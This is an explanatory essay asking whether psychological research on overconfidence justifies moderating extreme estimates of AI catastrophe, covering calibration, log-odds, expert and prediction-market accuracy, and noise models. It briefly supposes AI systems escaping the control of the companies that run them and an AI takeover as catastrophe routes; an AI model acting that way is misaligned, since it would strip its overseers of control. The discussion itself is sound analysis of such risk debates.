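# Does research on overconfidence justify moderating extreme probabilities of AI catastrophe?

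## Extreme estimates of AI catastrophe and the case for moderating them

"AI catastrophe" covers the worst outcomes people expect from artificial intelligence: human extinction, the death of a large share of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The two routes discussed most often are that people could use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and that AI systems could escape the control of the companies that run them. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no past frequency on which to base an estimate. Researchers, executives and commentators still assign it probabilities, nicknamed "p(doom)", which range from well below 1% to above 95%.

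A common reaction to that spread is that both ends are overconfident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who claim near-certainty are wrong more often than they expect, so on this view anyone near 0% or 100% should move toward the middle. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a similar position in August 2022. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, assuming world-changing AI arrives very soon. Such advice appeals to people largely because it sounds modest and they can give it without knowing anything about AI, which is also a reason to be suspicious of it.

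### Different numbers, different questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known person who thinks AI catastrophe is nearly certain. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Kevin Roose recalled in a September 2025 New York Times profile, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of doom below 0.01% in April 2024, and in May 2026 he still called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

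The estimate that caused the most alarm in 2026 came in September from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the probability at over 10% within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He was referring to future systems and rated current risks as low, as Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. That headline omits the word "over", which made 10% a minimum and left room for a much higher estimate. A figure of around 10% is not extreme in the sense at issue here, because someone who holds it would be unsurprised if nothing happened and not wholly astonished if something did. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy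 Gowers (2026), who describes himself as undecided, explains why he had put off thinking about the subject and remarks that in some circles even 30% within five years does not count as an extreme position.

These estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. Hubinger gave an outcome and a deadline, while Yudkowsky's 99.5%, as Roose retells it, had no deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that leave people alive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his estimate alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.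 One person can give quite different probabilities for these different meanings. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to an AI takeover.

Estimates are as easily confused when they rest on different conditions as when they describe different outcomes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would almost certainly end human life if its makers used today's methods. Yet when a podcast host asked Soares in October 2026 about the next ten years, he answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he does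 not think the outcome is inevitable. These views are consistent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he gives a 55% chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, and a 97% chance of extinction within the decade if they do. His overall probability of extinction by this route is then about 53%. A critic who wants Soares to moderate his estimate therefore has to specify whether they mean the conditional or the overall probability, because in this example the overall one is already close to 50%.

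An estimate can also change a lot depending on its deadline. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) cites automated forecasters that put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. He draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and says forecasters should tie a forecast to something objective, then set a date and wait. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. For these reasons, a university list of such estimates, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, includes a warning against comparing them directly.

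Some of the famous disagreement is therefore only apparent. Two invented people, Ana and Ben, can illustrate the real disagreement that remains. Both estimate the unconditional probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100. Ana says 99% and Ben says 0.1%.

Ana puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 99 percent, and Ben puts it at 0.1 percent. Whatever happens, one of them will have considered it very unlikely. If they have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged the probability badly, but their disagreement does not show that both have. Calling both of them overconfident requires the further claim that extreme probabilities are suspect in themselves.

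### Credence, calibration and log-odds

Ana's 99% is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone with a 70% credence that it will rain tomorrow should think $7 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it does.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster assigns 90% to each of 200 claims and about 180 turn out true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 turn out true, the forecaster should have said 75% and shows overprecision, which means being more certain that one's belief is accurate than one's record or evidence supports.

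Overprecision is narrower than overconfidence in the everyday sense. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish it from overrating one's own performance (a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three) and from overrating one's rank (she guesses that she came top when half the class beat her). Only overprecision bears directly on Ana and Ben, and much of the research on overconfidence is about something else. By Moore and Healy's count, only about 31% of the empirical studies examined overprecision, while 64% examined overrated performance. In the usual test of overprecision, people answer a numerical question, such as the length of the Nile, with a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, but their ranges contain it less than half the time.

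Percentages are an awkward scale for extreme credences because everything from one in a hundred to one in a billion falls between 0% and 1%. Log-odds spread that range out. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so 80% is 4 to 1 and 1% is 1 to 99. Log-odds here are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 50% at zero.

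| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (Ben) | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% (Ana) | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The step from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point but 2.31 in log-odds. The same step in log-odds up from 50% would end at about 91%. Log-odds are useful here because they track evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is ten times likelier if a claim is true than if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds wherever the person started. Evidence would have to multiply Ben's odds by 999 to bring him to even odds, but would only have to divide Ana's by 99. Ben's 0.1% is as far from even odds as 99.9% would be, so he is more extreme than Ana, though a reader who sees "99%" and "0.1%" side by side may well think otherwise.

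### From the laboratory to global risks

The advice to moderate extreme judgments predates the dispute about AI. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure would contain the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Alpert and Raiffa urged their readers to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning that they should widen their ranges and admit what they don't know.

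Yudkowsky was among those who applied this research to global catastrophes. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft survey for Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes the Alpert and Raiffa result and several like it, then applies them to experts who give reassurances. Yudkowsky imagines a specialist who knows more than anyone alive about a planet-wrecking explosive that a strong radio signal would set off. Asked about a weak signal, the specialist says "Impossible". Yudkowsky argues that when an expert says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model, the true calibration is probably more like twenty to one.

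That rule adjusts estimates drastically. A risk of one in a million becomes nearly 5%, almost fifty thousand times as large. Yudkowsky does not derive the figure of twenty and says that the conversion is inexact. Data he quotes elsewhere in the chapter would give an even larger adjustment. In one experiment on causes of death, people who gave odds of a million to one or more on their answers were right 90% of the time, which corresponds to odds of nine to one. But those were ordinary subjects comparing pairs of lethal events, and applying their results to a physicist who has calculated a risk is a large extrapolation.

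In Yudkowsky's chapter, correcting for overconfidence mostly raises the estimated danger, because he is mostly worried about people who are too sure of safety. He cites Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" to the proposal that a fission chain reaction could make a nuclear weapon, and the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded 15 megatons rather than the expected 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction in lithium-7. These examples would sway Ben more than Ana.

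Yudkowsky did not treat the rule as universal, however. He pointed out that some tiny probabilities are right, since ticket sellers would go broke if combinatorics could not correctly give a lottery ticket a one in a hundred million chance of winning. He also worried that people would use calibration research selectively against their opponents, and would end up slower to change their own minds than if they had never heard of it. And he denied that psychology could replace the study of the risk itself. To estimate the probability of an asteroid strike, for example, one has to look at astronomy and the historical record. He had once said there was a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, but in the chapter he called that statement "complete gibberish".

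Yudkowsky now holds one of the most extreme credences in the debate. Lawfare's review of his and Soares's book described his pessimism as stable since 2022, though much else about AI had changed. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still campaigning for the book's thesis in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Yudkowsky's own chapter could be used against him, since its exception does not obviously cover superintelligence, for which nobody has actuarial data. But the chapter also answers this objection. If you think someone is making a psychological error, he wrote, first demolish their factual errors, and if there are none, "what matters the psychology?" Soares compares his confidence to predicting a loss against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, where one can be sure of the result without knowing which piece will give checkmate. Calibration studies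 cannot settle whether AI is that kind of case, because the answer depends on facts about AI.

### The argument in five premises

Moderating an extreme estimate means moving it toward some less extreme value. In conversation, the argument for doing this tends to take one sentence, which is that people are overconfident and so should avoid extreme estimates. Getting from the research to a new number for Ana or Ben requires five premises, and people usually state only the first.

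1. Extreme judgments fail more often than the stated probabilities allow. Of the claims that people like Ana rate at 99%, more than one in a hundred must turn out false. Of the events that people like Ben rate at 0.1%, more than one in a thousand must happen.

2. These failures show an error that moderating corrects. A high failure rate is not enough for this. If most of the misses came from a handful of hopeless judges, or from trick questions that fool nearly everyone, then pulling in every extreme estimate would spoil sound judgments along with the bad ones.

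3. Credences about AI catastrophe are relevantly similar to the judgments that failed. The subjects in Yudkowsky's examples were guessing at egg production, common causes of death and the date on which they would finally hand in a thesis. Ana and Ben are judging one event without precedent, which may lie decades off. Perhaps that makes them less reliable than the thesis writers, perhaps it makes the comparison useless, but somebody has to argue the point.

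4. There is a definite value to move toward, which can be called the anchor. "The middle" suggests 50%, and an anchor there pulls Ana down and Ben up by about the same number of percentage points. With an anchor of 2%, perhaps because someone trusts a panel of forecasters who said so, Ana is almost entirely wrong and Ben has less than two points to travel. Humility in general does not favor either anchor.

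5. There is a definite rule for how far to move. If Ana goes a tenth of the way from 99% to 50%, she arrives at 94.1%. If she goes nine tenths of the way, she arrives at 54.9%. She could sincerely describe either as taking the research to heart. The rule also has to name a scale, since a tenth of the way in percentage points and a tenth of the way in log-odds are different distances.

Karnofsky's limits of 10% and 90% show how much the result depends on the choice of anchor and the distance moved. He was describing which estimates he could sympathize with in one scenario, not proposing a rule for everybody. But suppose Ana and Ben adopt his limits. Ana drops from 99% to 90%, which cuts her odds by a factor of 11, from 99 to 1 to 9 to 1, but she still believes that humanity is very probably doomed. Ben rises from 0.1% to 10%, which multiplies his odds by 111 and puts him at about the level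 that made Hubinger's post front-page news. This is an enormous change to ask of Ben without giving him a reason to choose 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

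## How often near-certain and near-impossible judgments turn out wrong

Psychologists have tested the first premise, about how often extreme judgments fail, for roughly fifty years, mostly by asking questions with known answers and counting the wrong answers. The evidence for the premise is strong when people say they are certain. It is weaker when people give a small probability to a rare event, as Ben does, and some of it points the other way.

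### Certainty in the laboratory

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran the best-known experiments in 1977, and Plous describes them in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In the first, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0.5 (a pure guess) to 1 (complete certainty). Only about 70% to 85% of the answers they rated 1 were right.

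Perhaps these people did not mean 100%. On a scale that stops at 1, someone might give the same top rating to an answer they are fairly sure of as to their own name. So the researchers switched to odds, which have no upper limit. Each question named two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning, and people said which one kills more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. Up to about 3 to 1, their odds matched their accuracy fairly well. Beyond that, accuracy hardly changed as the odds increased.

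| Stated odds of being right | Accuracy those odds imply | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | roughly 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 (after a lecture on odds) | 99.9% | about 83% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% or more | 85% to 90% |

Yudkowsky used the result in the bottom row in his chapter on global risks. People who gave those odds should have been wrong at most once in 10,000 answers, but they were wrong at least a thousand times as often.

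The figure for 1,000 to 1 comes from a rerun in which the researchers first spent twenty minutes explaining how odds relate to probabilities and handed out a conversion chart. Even with this help, people gave odds of at least 50 to 1 when about 4 to 1 would have been right.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also asked 42 subjects whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirty-nine said yes, although together they would have lost more than $140. In a last experiment, the researchers played the bets. Thirteen of 19 subjects agreed to take part, and they were wrong on 12% of the questions they bet on, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. Each would have lost between $1 and $11, but the researchers waived the debts. So people believed their stated odds enough to gamble on them, at least for small sums.

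Overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. In other experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest on questions people could barely answer. People who tried to tell European children's drawings from Asian ones were right 53% of the time but 68% confident on average. When people got more than 80% of the answers right, they were often underconfident. The choice of questions and statistical noise both strongly affect measured overconfidence, and so affect how much of it can be attributed to the person's judgment.

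### Experts miss about as often as novices

People do even worse when they have to give a range. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, and 43% of those ranges missed. Their performance was not unusually bad. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 such judgments in which 32% of the ranges missed. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% ranges usually contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time.

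The failure rate also depends heavily on the form of the question. People who claimed complete certainty in a choice between two answers were wrong 15% to 30% of the time, while people who said they were 90% sure that a range contained the right answer were wrong about half the time. No single formula converts stated confidence into how often people are right, which is a problem for any rule of thumb like Yudkowsky's twenty to one.

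Most of these studies asked students questions they had no reason to know the answers to, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps by giving the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group were experts on one half and novices on the other. The researchers told the students that if their 90% ranges were well calibrated, about four of the 40 would miss the correct answer.

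The experts' and novices' ranges both contained the truth far less than 90% of the time. On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. On questions about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts did somewhat better than the novices, at 43% against 36%.

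The experts did know more. The midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, which by itself would have raised their success rate. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, which cancelled nearly all of that advantage. For example, someone who knows the housing market may say a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000, while a novice would say $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, only the novice's range contains the price, though most buyers would still find the expert's estimate more useful.

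McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to guess the experts' success rate on the percentage questions. The students guessed about 75%, which was too high. Overestimating experts in this way is a serious mistake in any field, including AI research. An expert's best guess deserves more weight than a novice's, but an expert's claim to be 90% sure may not.

One exception is a study, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, of professional auditors whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time. But the experimenters gave the auditors detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, and the study included no novices, so it can't show that knowing about auditing was what helped.

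### Forecasts of real events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent close to twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, which, unlike the answers to trivia questions, nobody could look up. A review of his later book *Superforecasting* says the project collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. David Epstein's essay *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not.

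These two numbers come from a coarse rating scale, though people often quote them as if the experts had given probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked each expert to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for instance whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position, with the ratings adding up to 10. An expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance had to round it to 0 or to 10%. If a rating of 0 could mean anything under 5%, then up to 5% of the events rated 0 could have happened without any error by the experts. In fact 15% happened, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less than if a rating of 0 had meant exactly 0%.

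The experts also did better than chance at ruling outcomes out. Exactly one of the three outcomes had to happen, so an outcome picked at random would have come true one time in three. The outcomes the experts dismissed came true less than half that often. Tetlock and his co-authors later complained in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers keen to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

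Tetlock's experts had no training in probability and little feedback on their forecasts. A later project gave forecasters both. From 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team entered with thousands of volunteers. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 of the team's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Overall, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% accurate, so they were overconfident by only about two percentage points. One hour of training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone. Among trained people who worked in teams, it was 0.7 points.

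The forecasters did much worse at the extreme end. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which is fairly close. But the 7.8% of forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. The worst of these were made soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out.

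The choice of questions also affects this result. The agency wanted hard cases, so it rejected questions about events it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Anyone who claimed certainty at the start was therefore disagreeing with the agency. It would have rejected a question about an event that everyone agreed had a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the 84% doesn't measure how forecasters handle such events.

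Weather forecasters show that confident people can be right about as often as they claim. Plous compares their predictions of rain with physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while the physicians' patients had pneumonia considerably less often than the physicians thought. Plous also says that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. Like weather forecasters, they regularly find out whether they were right. Students' errors on trivia questions would be a poor reason for a forecaster with that kind of record to avoid saying 95%.

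### Small probabilities of rare events

Most studies of certainty don't separate judgments that something is nearly impossible, like Ben's 0.1% chance of extinction, from judgments that something is nearly certain. Logically, a 0.1% chance of extinction is the same as a 99.9% chance of no extinction. Moore and colleagues took the outcome a forecaster thought most likely and counted its probability as the forecaster's confidence. By that method, a person who gives a coup a 1% chance is 99% confident that there will be no coup, and is grouped with a person who gives a coup a 99% chance. But if people overestimate the chances of rare, dramatic events, both could be overestimating the chance of a coup, which would make the first person underconfident and the second overconfident.

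People do overestimate some rare events, and by a lot. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a starting point, the researchers told one group that 50,000 people a year die in motor vehicle accidents, and told the other that 1,000 die by electrocution. These are some of the averages (geometric means, which a few huge guesses distort less):

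| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, vehicle group | Estimate, electrocution group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students greatly overestimated deaths from rare causes and greatly underestimated deaths from common ones. The vehicle group's estimates switched from too high to too low at around 800 deaths a year. In a population of about 205 million, two botulism deaths amount to a yearly risk of roughly one in 100 million per person. The vehicle group's average estimate amounts to about one in 540,000. This is almost 200 times too high, so correcting it would mean moving it further from 50%.

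The students overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and fires even compared with other causes of similar frequency, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic causes like diabetes and asthma. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through half a year's worth of the local newspaper and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. Subjects who were told about such biases and asked to correct for them did no better.

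It is therefore unclear whether Ben's estimate, if wrong, is too low or too high. He might resemble Tetlock's experts, who dismissed too many things that went on to happen. Or he might resemble the students who overestimated deaths from botulism, in which case even 0.1% is too high. AI catastrophe is dramatic, and newspapers cover it. But the students were estimating statistics that a government office had already compiled, and a bias in recalling how often something happens may not carry over to something that has never happened.

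### What prediction markets add

Prediction markets offer far more data on small probabilities of real events. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 5 cents as a 5% probability. In *Makers or Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan collected 313,972 Kalshi prices, dating from ten days before each market closed up to its last trade. About a third were 10 cents or less.

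Those cheap contracts were terrible buys, losing more than 60% of the money spent on them on average, fees included. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the "yes" prices. By that line, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 3.4% of the time, and an event priced at 95 cents about 96.5% of the time. So the low prices were too high and the high prices slightly too low, the opposite of what Tetlock found in experts. (The line is only a rough guide at the very edge. At 1 cent it gives a frequency below zero.)

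Polymarket shows the same pattern. A Princeton thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), covers 188,509 Polymarket markets and finds longshots overpriced in every subject area, more so when the event is further off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examines both Kalshi and Polymarket and also finds long-range prices too close to 50%. On either exchange, a contract priced at 70 cents a month before the event was worth about 75 cents.

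Not every market errs in this direction. Le found Kalshi's weather prices too extreme in the last day before the result. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found Kalshi's sports prices well calibrated midway through a contract's life but badly off in its last ten minutes, possibly because people holding losing bets were buying insurance. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reports excellent calibration for prices of 0% to 5% and 95% to 100%. This conflicts with the thesis, but the analysis had usable price histories for only about 2,000 markets.

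A market price also comes from trades among people who disagree, so it isn't one person's belief. Some of them may buy longshots for the same reason that others buy lottery tickets. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the Kalshi pattern by assuming modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overrate small chances. Market data can therefore show that a published 5% is often too high, but not how often an individual who sincerely says 5% is wrong.

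A more basic limitation is that neither analysis isolates probabilities as low as Ben's 0.1%. Le's main analysis leaves out every price below 5 cents or above 95. Kalshi's prices come in whole cents, so the lowest probability anyone can express there is 1%, ten times Ben's estimate. The LessWrong analysis groups all estimates from 0% to 5%, which combines Ben's with estimates up to fifty times as high.

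Overall accuracy scores don't show how often extreme forecasts are wrong either. *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a company study of 2.3 million bets, in which Kalshi's markets had a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Both scores are good, but Brier scores barely change when a very small probability is wrong by a large factor. If ten out of 1,000 events happen, a forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance scores 0.00990, and one who gives each a 0.1% chance scores 0.00998, even though the second forecaster's probability is too low by a factor of ten.

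### How many cases a 0.1% claim needs

Suppose Ben says he has a good record with small probabilities. He has given 0.1% to many events, and none of them happened. How many would there have to be before this record supported his number?

Call the true rate at which such events happen p, and suppose there were N of them, all independent. The chance that none happened is (1−p)^N. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record, so

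(1−p)^N = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1−p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1−p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/N.

With 100 cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1%, the rate that Ana's 99% implies, takes about 300 cases without a failure. Lowering it to Ben's 0.1% takes about 3,000, or about 4,750 if one of the events happens. A person who made one such forecast every day would need more than eight years to reach 3,000.

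A small experiment can show that a forecaster is overconfident at the extremes, but it can't show that one is well calibrated there. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.1% to each of 100 independent events and two of them happened. That would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see two or more happen only about once in 200 such sets. This is partly why the literature contains so many demonstrations of overconfidence and so few of justified confidence at the extremes.

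The cases also have to be independent, and large datasets tend to contain far fewer separate events than they appear to. Moore and colleagues had almost 39,000 forecasts of absolute certainty, but only 344 questions. Even if someone had answered all 344 correctly with total confidence, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 0.9%, nine times too high to support a claim like Ben's. On Polymarket, many contracts depend on the same election or game. When the Princeton thesis accounted for this, its margins of error grew considerably, and two of its results for particular time ranges were no longer statistically significant.

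NASA's official estimate of the space shuttle's risk was far lower than its flight record could support. Plous notes that before the Challenger disaster, NASA put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 launches, though he allows that it may have needed to look confident rather than been so. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and by the calculation above, that record is compatible with a risk of about 12% per flight. Challenger exploded on the 25th flight. If the official figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about one in 4,000. To support the figure from launches alone, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a failure, which would take more than 800 years at one a day. Any support for the figure had to come from an analysis of how the shuttle's parts might fail, and the figure could be no more reliable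 than that analysis.

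## What measured overconfidence does and does not show about a judge

A gap between confidence and accuracy can appear even when every underlying belief is exactly right, and its size depends on which questions researchers ask and how they word them. So the frequent failures of people who say they are certain don't by themselves show that those people weigh evidence badly, or that Ana and Ben probably do. This bears on the second premise, that the failures show an error which moderating corrects.

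### Noise alone can look like overconfidence

Suppose a forecaster, Carla, considers 3,000 events. A third of them have a 10% chance of happening, a third 50% and a third 90%, and she always believes the correct probability. But the probabilities she states contain random errors. When she believes 10% or 90%, she says 50% one time in five. When she believes 50%, she says 10% one time in five and 90% one time in five.

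| True chance (and Carla's belief) | Says 10% | Says 50% | Says 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| 90% | 0 | 200 | 800 |

Carla rated 1,000 events at 90%. Of these, 800 really had a 90% chance, so 720 happened. The other 200 had a 50% chance, so 100 happened. In all, 820 happened, or 82%, so Carla looks overconfident.

Sorting the same statements by the true chance makes her look underconfident. Of the 1,000 events that really had a 90% chance, she gave 800 a rating of 90% and 200 a rating of 50%, an average of 82%. The same pattern holds at the low end, where the events she rates at 10% happen 18% of the time, and the events with a true chance of 10% get an average rating of 18%.

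The same thing happens in real data. Psychologists who compared people's estimates with objective probabilities generally found the estimates too cautious, while calibration researchers, who sorted answers by stated confidence, found people overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. A model in which people form a true judgment but report it with random error reproduced the pattern.

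Noise matters most at the top of the scale because nobody can report more than 100%, so an answer marked 100% may overstate a confidence of 85% but can't understate a higher one. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) fitted a noise model with one adjustable number to almost 40,000 quiz answers from their own laboratory. The model matched the calibration curve closely while assuming only modest noise, typically about 14 percentage points. Noise alone would therefore produce some of the wrong answers that people mark as certain.

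Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, object that this argument applies only to results that depend on how the answers are grouped. Grouping doesn't change average confidence or average accuracy, so people who are 75% confident on average and 68% correct are overconfident. Harvey (1997) similarly says that those who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" for something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

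Noise can also distort the averages. Suppose a researcher scores Carla on whichever outcome she favors, as Moore and colleagues did with their tournament forecasters, so that her 10% counts as 90% confidence that the event won't happen. If her 50% statements are treated as coin flips, she is about 77% confident on average and 71% accurate. Noise alone has made her about five points overconfident. Juslin and colleagues point out that on a scale from 0% to 100%, random errors near the ends are indistinguishable from a real bias.

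In Fischhoff's experiments, some people were willing to bet on their answers. Misreporting is a poor explanation for their overconfidence, since anyone who had misstated their odds could have declined the bet. Offering a bet wouldn't correct an error in the belief itself, such as a false memory, but a person who makes that error really is too sure.

### Trick questions

Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong when asked, presumably because New York has colder winters and colder cities usually lie farther north. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that quizzes contain far too many questions like this, because the people who write them want to test the limits of what others know.

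In their theory, someone who can't recall the answer looks for a cue and is as confident as the cue is reliable. To pick the larger of two West German cities, for example, you could ask whether only one had a team in the top soccer league. In the late 1980s, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. A person who relied on that cue and claimed 91% confidence would be perfectly calibrated over all the pairs it applied to. If a quizmaster chose mostly pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong city, that person would get fewer right but would still be 91% confident.

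They tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For a second set of questions, 25 cities were chosen at random from West Germany's 65 largest, and the students compared the populations of the two cities in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| | General-knowledge quiz | Randomly drawn cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
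| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Answers correct | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Correct when "100%" sure | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared when the cities were chosen at random, but the bottom row matters more for the case against Ana. There, wrong answers fell only from 28% to 9% of those given with certainty. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to people misremembering facts they think they recall outright.

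The students had some idea that their "100%" answers were not always correct. Asked at the end what share of those answers were correct, they guessed 93%, and the true figure across both sets was 88.8%. The researchers had also warned half of the students beforehand that people tend to overestimate their knowledge. The warning had no detectable effect on their confidence, which suggests that a general reminder to be humble may not do much.

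As a group, the students also estimated their scores on the 50 quiz questions well, guessing only about one too few on average. On the random cities they guessed about nine too few in every 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people estimate their score from how they have done on similar quizzes, which are usually full of tricky questions. Brenner and colleagues tested Gigerenzer's broader suggestion that overconfidence disappears when people judge frequencies instead of single cases. They had 39 Stanford students read a personality profile and predict answers to questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?" Some students judged one person with the profile, and others judged what percentage of such people would give each answer. Both groups were about equally overconfident, with overall confidence of 72.1% and accuracy of 59.6%.

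By 1998, Juslin and colleagues had compared 35 sets of questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population with 95 sets that were selected in some other way or whose selection was not explained. Average confidence was 73% for both groups, but accuracy was 72% for the random sets and 64% for the others.

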